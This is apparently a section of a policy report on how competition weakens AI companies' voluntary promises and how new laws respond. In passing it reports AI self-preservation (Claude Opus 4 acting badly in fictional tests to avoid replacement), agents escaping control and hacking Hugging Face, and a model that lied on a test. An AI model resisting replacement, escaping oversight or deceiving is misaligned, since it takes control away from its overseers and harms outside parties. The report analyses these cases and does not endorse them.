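Some companies have made promises that outsiders could check if they had the records. In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, that include paying data workers at least a local living wage. In 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor, had dismissed more than 200 people who rated answers from Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and that it audits its suppliers. Some of these raters earned far more than a living wage, so Google did not necessarily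 break the 2022 promise. But its reply shows how a company can promise to protect workers and then assign responsibility for their conditions to a contractor.

Competition improves conditions for some data workers. AI companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers well to write and check difficult training examples, because these experts are scarce and have other offers, while the Kenyan labellers were easy to replace.

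### What Anthropic does for its models

No one knows whether AI systems have interests, but Anthropic has gone further than its main rivals in acting on the possibility that they do. In August 2025 it let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown what the company called apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. The models may end a conversation only as a last resort, and not when a user might be about to hurt themselves or someone else. The user can start a new conversation at once, so Anthropic loses almost no business.

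In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls this a "small and low-cost first step". A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and storing it costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Protecting the weights from theft costs more, but Anthropic has to do that for its current models anyway.

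Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences about future models, but it does not promise to act on those preferences. Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses in a trial interview included a request for more help for users attached to a retiring model, and the company later published a support page for those users.

Keeping an old model available to the public is much more expensive, because it occupies chips that could run a newer one. Anthropic estimates that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and its *Model deprecations* page says it retires models to make room for new releases. Keeping models available for their own welfare would therefore conflict with competing with other developers, and Anthropic has made no general promise to do so. In 2026 it made an exception for Claude Opus 3, keeping it available to paying users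 and giving it a blog for its essays. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the model as beloved by many users, so the exception pleased customers too. The company says it will act on models' preferences "at least when the cost of doing so is low".

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's promise to keep model weights a step beyond anything at other laboratories. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it discussed users' attachment to the model but not the model's possible interests or what would happen to its weights. *AI Welfare Before Certainty* (Bartak, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's published policy of uncertainty about AI welfare with practical commitments like Anthropic's.

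Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI rejects the idea of model welfare in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He argues that consciousness probably requires a living body. He also argues that Anthropic's evidence is circular, because Claude's uncertainty about its moral status proves nothing when Anthropic trains it on a document that describes that status as uncertain. His greatest worry is safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already hard to control, and agents that believed humans were wrongly imprisoning them might be much harder.

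Anthropic expects some of its welfare measures to make models safer. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved badly to avoid replacement when it had no other way to object, and promising to preserve models may make them less likely to resist. If Suleyman is right, however, the harm from model welfare work is far greater than the expense of storing models.

These measures probably survive partly because they cost little. None of them delays a new model, and a rival gains almost nothing by doing without them. But cost can't explain why other companies haven't copied them, since a rival could store its old weights for the same small sum. Suleyman refuses on principle, and other companies may not think the question matters yet. Anthropic's measures also haven't been tested much, because most are only about a year old. A chip shortage that forced Anthropic to choose between Opus 3 and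 a new product would test them better.

### Who can complain, sue or leave

The table ranks the four groups by how much they can do when a company treats them badly.

| Rank | Group | Complain | Sue | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Users | Yes, and companies respond quickly | Yes, and states sue for them | Yes, to a rival |
| 2 | People a model treats unfairly | Only if they find out | Yes, under discrimination law | Rarely, because someone else chose the product |
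| 3 | Data workers | Yes, at the risk of losing work | With difficulty, often across borders | Yes, but often to no better job |
| 4 | AI systems | Only in ways their developer allows | No | At most, one conversation |

Users have the most power, but it protects them only from things they dislike. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days because users complained about excessive praise, but a few months later it brought GPT-4o back because users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Children and people in crisis may enjoy a product that harms them, so they depend more on parents, reporters and attorneys general to protect them.

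The order of the middle two is debatable. Data workers know what happened to them, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model was involved. But an applicant who does find out has a clear legal claim in many countries, while data workers may first have to prove that the AI company is responsible for them, as the Kenyan moderators had to do with Meta.

AI systems have the least power of these groups, yet Anthropic appears to have kept its promises to them so far, while some data workers didn't get the counselling they needed. A group's power matters most when a promise to it becomes expensive to keep, and Anthropic has mostly avoided making such promises to its models.

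## What people inside the industry say

Users and data workers see what a company decided, but its employees may also see why, so they are the best witnesses to what it would have done without rivals. They also have interests of their own. Current employees may own shares in the company and need to believe their work is worthwhile, and former employees have to justify leaving. Testimony deserves more weight when the speaker loses something by giving it, or when people with opposing interests agree on it, but only if they were in a position to see what they describe.

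### Ethics work and launch dates

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethical principles into their companies' products. The workers struggled to get ethics prioritised in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded measurable results, and few ethical improvements could be measured convincingly. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on.

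People who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. A company that relies on employees to take that risk will probably hear about fewer problems than those employees notice.

A monopolist can have launch dates and reorganisations too, but a launch is harder to postpone when a competitor is about to release something similar. These interviews therefore show how competition could weaken a fairness review without anyone deciding to weaken it. However, ethics staff have a professional reason to think companies undervalue ethics.

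The more recent studies by Deng and colleagues and by Reuel and colleagues report similar findings, but ordinary neglect would again explain them just as well as competition would.

### How 272 experts ranked competition

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can change their minds without deferring to a famous colleague. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used three rounds to assess 24 risks over the next five years. Experts rated the severity of the risks they knew about from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses).

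The table shows the four risks with the highest average severity. "Mitigations" means that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For the last column, each expert chose three top concerns from all 24 risks.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Experts naming it a top concern |
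|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not among the five most chosen |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

Competition is tied for first place in severity, though the scores are too close for the order to mean much. The experts were estimating how bad the results of competition would be. Their ratings can't show that competition makes AI less safe, because the survey's definition of competitive dynamics already included the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases.

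The effect of mitigations is more informative. With them, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for the other three risks. The experts may think that restraining racing is easier than containing dangerous capabilities. But the study left the mitigations vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

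The experts disagreed most about priorities. The most common top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only about a quarter of their lists. Competition may have ranked lower on these lists because people worry more about a disaster than about a condition that makes disasters more likely. Some experts understood risks to AI welfare as harm to AI systems and others as harm to humans, so the survey provides little evidence about promises on model welfare.

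### A statement from 1,171 employees

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for an immediate one.

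The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive, and the head of AI safety at Google. Rivals seldom agree so publicly, which makes their account of the pressure more credible. But they share an interest in this explanation, because it makes the speed of development look forced on companies rather than chosen by them, and several of the signatories help set that speed. An ordinary Anthropic employee also risked little by signing when the chief executive had signed too.

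Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment added to *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI's slower release of Astra and Anthropic's training delay show that the companies could delay by a few weeks despite competitive pressure, but neither stopped, so Gao may still be right. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

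### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), he said the companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

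Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he stood to lose money if his warning hurt that company.

The researcher who resigned had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Fortune (2026) complained that he had offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring warnings. He may have been unable to share confidential material, but without it his resignation is evidence of a well-placed researcher's fears and doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise.

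Neither company immediately answered Huamani's request for comment. Some of Coxon's former colleagues responded. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also thought the company was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

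Dario Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger to the world but was less willing to accept the criticism of his own company. In a reply unusual for a chief executive, he said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026). But in a television interview that month, he said Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost at once, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026).

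By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Reuters had recently reported that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which gives the reply some support. Robinson's old job gave him a much better view of OpenAI's transparency than most employees have, but his criticism doesn't show that competition contributed to the cultural problems.

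On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. It's unclear whether following this advice would strengthen the companies' promises. The fear of losing more researchers may have contributed to OpenAI's pause in August, so the possibility of resignations can restrain a company. But once those researchers leave, fewer people remain to object to the next launch.

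### How good intentions can make racing easier

The most detailed insider account is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for nearly two years, first in research and then leading a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's leaders are sincere but argues that their sincerity is part of the problem. If employees believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have a moral reason to keep it ahead. They can then justify weakening a safety promise that would slow it down.

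In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. Zarkesh cites Anthropic's decisions to drop its duty to pause and to keep zero data retention, which it had planned to end. Under this arrangement, the company does not store business customers' data. Stored data can help a company detect misuse, but many businesses don't want their data stored, so the reversal was probably due to competition for customers rather than the race for a better model.

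Zarkesh also thinks the company has a reason to believe the worst of its competitors, because trusting them would make racing them harder to justify. Coxon made a similar point to Axios, saying there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this distrust is called enmity, and doubling a rival's enmity halves the level of safety that a narrow leader can maintain. The model treats enmity as fixed, but if Zarkesh is right, racing increases it, which makes racing seem more necessary.

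Two former employees are a small sample, and both had already decided to leave. Anthropic's distrust may also be justified. Zarkesh formed some of these views after leaving, during hundreds of conversations that included employees of other laboratories, who would defend their own employers. But the letter is more credible because Zarkesh also praises Anthropic for delaying training, embedding evaluators and moving researchers to safety work. A former employee with a grudge would be more likely to leave these out.

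In the letter, Zarkesh also called OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining losses "a true olive branch" and worried that Anthropic would find reasonable objections to any shared limit on speed. Kaplan's reply eight days later was more cooperative than Zarkesh had feared, but it did raise objections. The objections may well be correct, and Zarkesh had already described pretraining loss as a very rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

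### Can a leading company start a race to the top?

Amodei believes that a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and sharing detailed risk analyses helps the public oversee AI. A responsible practice can also attract recruits who care about it. Once a few of them tell rivals that it won them over, he says, the rivals take more interest in it "almost without fail". He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

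Amodei had a chance to defend this strategy in October, after Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic on X. As Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported, Amodei replied with nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost the company commercially but made AI safer:

- supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law
- strict safeguards against biological weapons
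- holding back Mythos
- publishing an essay on AI policy
- refusing the Pentagon's terms
- supporting limits on chip exports to China
- refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies
- publishing long risk reports and system cards
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Only the Mythos decision clearly delayed a new model. Amodei puts the delay at four months, because Anthropic had its first models of this class in February, and says the company probably gave up "a significant chunk" of its lead. Some of those four months would have passed anyway, since a company needs time to prepare a model for sale. Most of the other decisions lost Anthropic money or political goodwill. The biological safeguards also annoy customers, and Amodei says rivals sometimes use them to sell against Anthropic. Export limits are a less convincing sacrifice because they also hold back Chinese competitors.

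Mowshowitz lists nine complaints that Calvin makes about Anthropic. Four are about speed: Anthropic is designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, lets Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing to accelerate its research. Two are about its weaker safety rules. The other three are about a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's intrusions into outside systems on a configuration mistake, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions had downsides but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

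Amodei described the four complaints about speed as ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better, but Calvin is worried about that ordinary business. A long list of sacrifices doesn't answer a complaint about acceleration, because a company can make large sacrifices and still speed up the race.

Amodei admits that this is "a real tension". A leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards better practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Nobody has measured either effect, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose other companies copy Anthropic's practices and this cuts the danger from AI by a fifth, from 100 units to 80. If the faster race then raises the remaining danger by a tenth, the total is 88, and the strategy has helped. If it raises that danger by half, the total is 120, and the world would have been safer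 without the leader. The strategy breaks even if the increase is a quarter.

Mowshowitz thinks the exchange is bad because he considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can start a race to the top from second place, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for accepting the danger of leading.

He also objects that recruits may cite a safety practice that didn't decide their choice, because they need to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there. Competitors would then overestimate how much the practice matters to researchers. Copying it could still improve safety for a while, but a company that did so only to attract staff would have little reason to continue after finding that staff didn't care.

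### Which practices rivals copied

The best test of Amodei's argument is what his competitors have done. The table covers six practices.

| Practice | First to adopt it | What rivals did | Cost of copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months | Low |
| Promising to pause alone if a model is too dangerous | Anthropic, 2023 | Other leading companies made similar promises, but all have since weakened or dropped them, as Anthropic has | Potentially enormous |
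| Giving outside evaluators deep access | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI made similar agreements a month later | Moderate: staff time and embarrassing findings |
| Publishing pretraining losses | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic published its own within weeks | High: reveals closely guarded information |
| Making biological safeguards unusually strict | Anthropic | Some sell against Anthropic on this point, according to Amodei | Moderate: annoys customers |
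| Promising to keep the weights of retired models | Anthropic, 2025 | Its main rivals have not followed | Very low |

The practices that spread are ones outsiders can see, as Amodei's mechanism would predict. A recruit can tell OpenAI that they chose Anthropic for its evaluators, but they can't know whether Anthropic's safety tests are more thorough. Competition for staff therefore mostly improves what outsiders can observe, a weakness Holmstrom and Milgrom found in other rewards.

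Other companies' adoption of similar safety frameworks doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced them. *Two Anthropics* argues that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity. This fits the timing, since several of the companies had signed the White House commitments two months before Anthropic published its framework. But CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. This is stronger evidence than Amodei's own account because a critic has little reason to concede it.

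A promise also doesn't spread just because it is visible and easy to keep. Hardly any customers or recruits seem to ask for a promise to keep old model weights, so rivals gain little by copying it. By contrast, Anthropic followed the other company in publishing pretraining losses, even though doing so meant a sacrifice. Neither company was obviously competing for staff or customers when it published them. Both wanted an agreement on speed, and each needed to show the other that it was serious. This looks more like negotiation between rivals than a race to the top.

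Companies can copy weaker promises too. Anthropic made its duty to delay depend on its rivals about a year after Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their competitor clauses. But Anthropic already had its own provision about competitors, so it's hard to tell who followed whom.

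## Promises backed by law compared with voluntary ones

A company is free to weaken a voluntary promise to match a rival's. A legal duty should remove that freedom and, if it binds every competitor, most of the disadvantage of keeping the promise. The European Union and three American states have now turned some of the AI companies' promises into law.

### What the four laws require

The three state laws are very similar. They place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires such a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day it releases a new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may not mislead the public about these risks or punish safety staff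 who report serious dangers to the authorities.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this and creates an oversight office that can demand further disclosures, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an outside body, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

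The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest penalty |
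|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report on each new model | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same, and register with the oversight office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same as California, and a yearly outside audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
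| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the most powerful models and reduce serious risks | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year as of early 2026. At that rate the company takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, and the largest EU fine would be about $600 million. In the worked example with four promises, the company would keep its safety test after its rival dropped it only if the penalty were above $55 million.

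The state laws were stricter in draft. New York's legislature first set penalties ten times as high as those in the final law. Its original bill also barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against parts of it.

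### The promises that the laws leave out

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The state laws therefore cover transparency about extreme dangers. They cover safety testing only indirectly, by holding a company to whatever tests it promises in its framework. They impose no duties concerning bias, the pay and conditions of data workers, or model welfare.

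Legislators have had less success with separate laws against discrimination by AI. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending do not discriminate. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a narrower version and postponed it until the end of June 2026. The dispute over narrowing it continued into 2026.

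The EU AI Act requires companies to check for bias in the data behind high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission presented the delay as part of a plan to make European business more competitive. Competition between economies may therefore weaken a legal duty much as competition between companies weakens a voluntary one.

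Ordinary discrimination law still applies to decisions made with AI, but it does little for people who never find out that a model treated them unfairly. A duty to look for bias in advance would protect them better, but governments have been slow to enforce one.

### What changed after SB 53 took effect

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law improved disclosure. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

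One unintended effect is that companies have written separate and sometimes weaker promises to comply with the law. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the weaker framework for which Nathan Calvin criticised it. According to Gallagher, that framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which focuses on "specific regulatory obligations", and kept its older safety framework alongside it. This is a predictable response to a law that punishes companies for breaking promises but doesn't require them to promise much.

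The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that publishes Gallagher's article, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. Fortune (2026) reported an early accusation in February. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high hacking risk, and the Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability.

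The accusation in September was simpler. OpenAI's new framework commits the company to placing each model in one of three risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. As with Google's late system card, competition is a good explanation for the missing tiers only if OpenAI hadn't finished the assessments.

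Gallagher also questions Google's February update to its Deep Think system. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material improvement, and the updated system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated system had been running on that model all along.

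These accusations come from a critic of the companies, but they resemble a case from before the law. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Companies have used this kind of defense both before and after SB 53, but California's attorney general can now ask a court to decide whether they are right.

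### A company can still lower its own standard

SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to allow a company to weaken a rule on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. The law was already in force when Anthropic removed its general duty to pause in February 2026, but it did not prevent the change. Anthropic published its reasons at the same time as the change.

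The rule on publishing changes still makes it harder for a company to narrow a promise quietly. In 2025 xAI dropped its commitment to outside testing without a clear justification, and a large developer that did this now would have to explain itself. But the rule doesn't reduce the competitive disadvantage of keeping a promise. A rival can write a shorter test into its framework, and the company with the longer test still loses time.

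SB 53 sets the same deadline for every large developer to publish a report on a new model. A delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro's system card would now be harder to defend, although the law makes an exception for models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation.

California's duty to report AI incidents failed its first important test. A company must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury, or if the incident meets one of the law's other narrow definitions. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, so in this case voluntary disclosure went further than California law required. But Hugging Face already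 knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that EU law did require a report, but may not require one for future incidents.

### Two agreements without penalties

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

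The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord mentions possible future laws and that Dario Amodei called it only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that some of the signatories already followed several of the accord's practices. Continuing those practices would therefore not show that the accord had changed anything.

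The voluntary accord is more ambitious than SB 53 on outside checks. It calls for an independent auditor, while the California law only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. Anthropic's two frameworks differ in the same way. Companies seem willing to promise more when nobody can fine them for failing, so the wording of a voluntary promise is a poor guide to how well it will last.

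The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to arrange outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta, so a signatory that delays a model for outside testing could still lose ground to a close rival.

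### Older laws can reach voluntary promises

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, under unfair competition and public nuisance laws much older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its experimental models under strict control, and that for weeks before the attack the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

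California has yet to prove any of this. If it succeeds, a company could face legal penalties for misleading the public about its precautions, even where no AI law requires those precautions. Such a ruling would strengthen promises that companies have already made. It could also lead companies to make vaguer promises, as SB 53 seems to have done.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported signs in early October that the FTC's inquiry was growing. CBS News later reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the company said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs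 its models. Like the states' suits over harm to users, the inquiry may influence companies before any court rules.

### Objections to relying on law

One objection is that a law can make a weak standard permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that SB 53 would allow a framework in which a company admits to doing almost nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. California often amends its laws, but Congress might take years to improve a federal version. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, since rules written too early may not work. Two of the contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but the argument is reasonable while nobody knows which tests work best.

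California may soon strengthen its AI safety rules. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for minimum standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Common standards would stop a company from gaining an advantage by writing itself an easier framework. But these are only recommendations, and in March the White House proposed overriding state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety requirements.

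The Illinois audits could also be weak. An auditor will check whether a company followed its framework, which proves little if the framework is easy to follow. Certification of chemical companies under Responsible Care had a similar weakness. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid based on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor, as bond issuers hire credit rating agencies.

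Critics also argue that regulation favours large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had requested a tougher law in California, which makes this suspicion understandable. The state laws address the concern by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the most demanding duties. However, a small company may still build a dangerous model, and releasing it carelessly could trigger OpenAI's competitor clause.

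Finally, companies might move their work to places without such laws. A company that still wanted American customers would gain little by moving, because the RAISE Act covers models a company deploys in New York as well as those it develops there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will sell their models everywhere in the country. The EU's rules likewise cover any developer that sells there.

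This reply works better for competition over customers than for the race to build the most capable AI. The vaccine makers kept their pledge partly because none of them could sell to Americans without the regulator's approval. A Chinese laboratory can train a stronger model without selling it in New York or Europe, so an American company that fears losing to that laboratory will still feel pressure to hurry.
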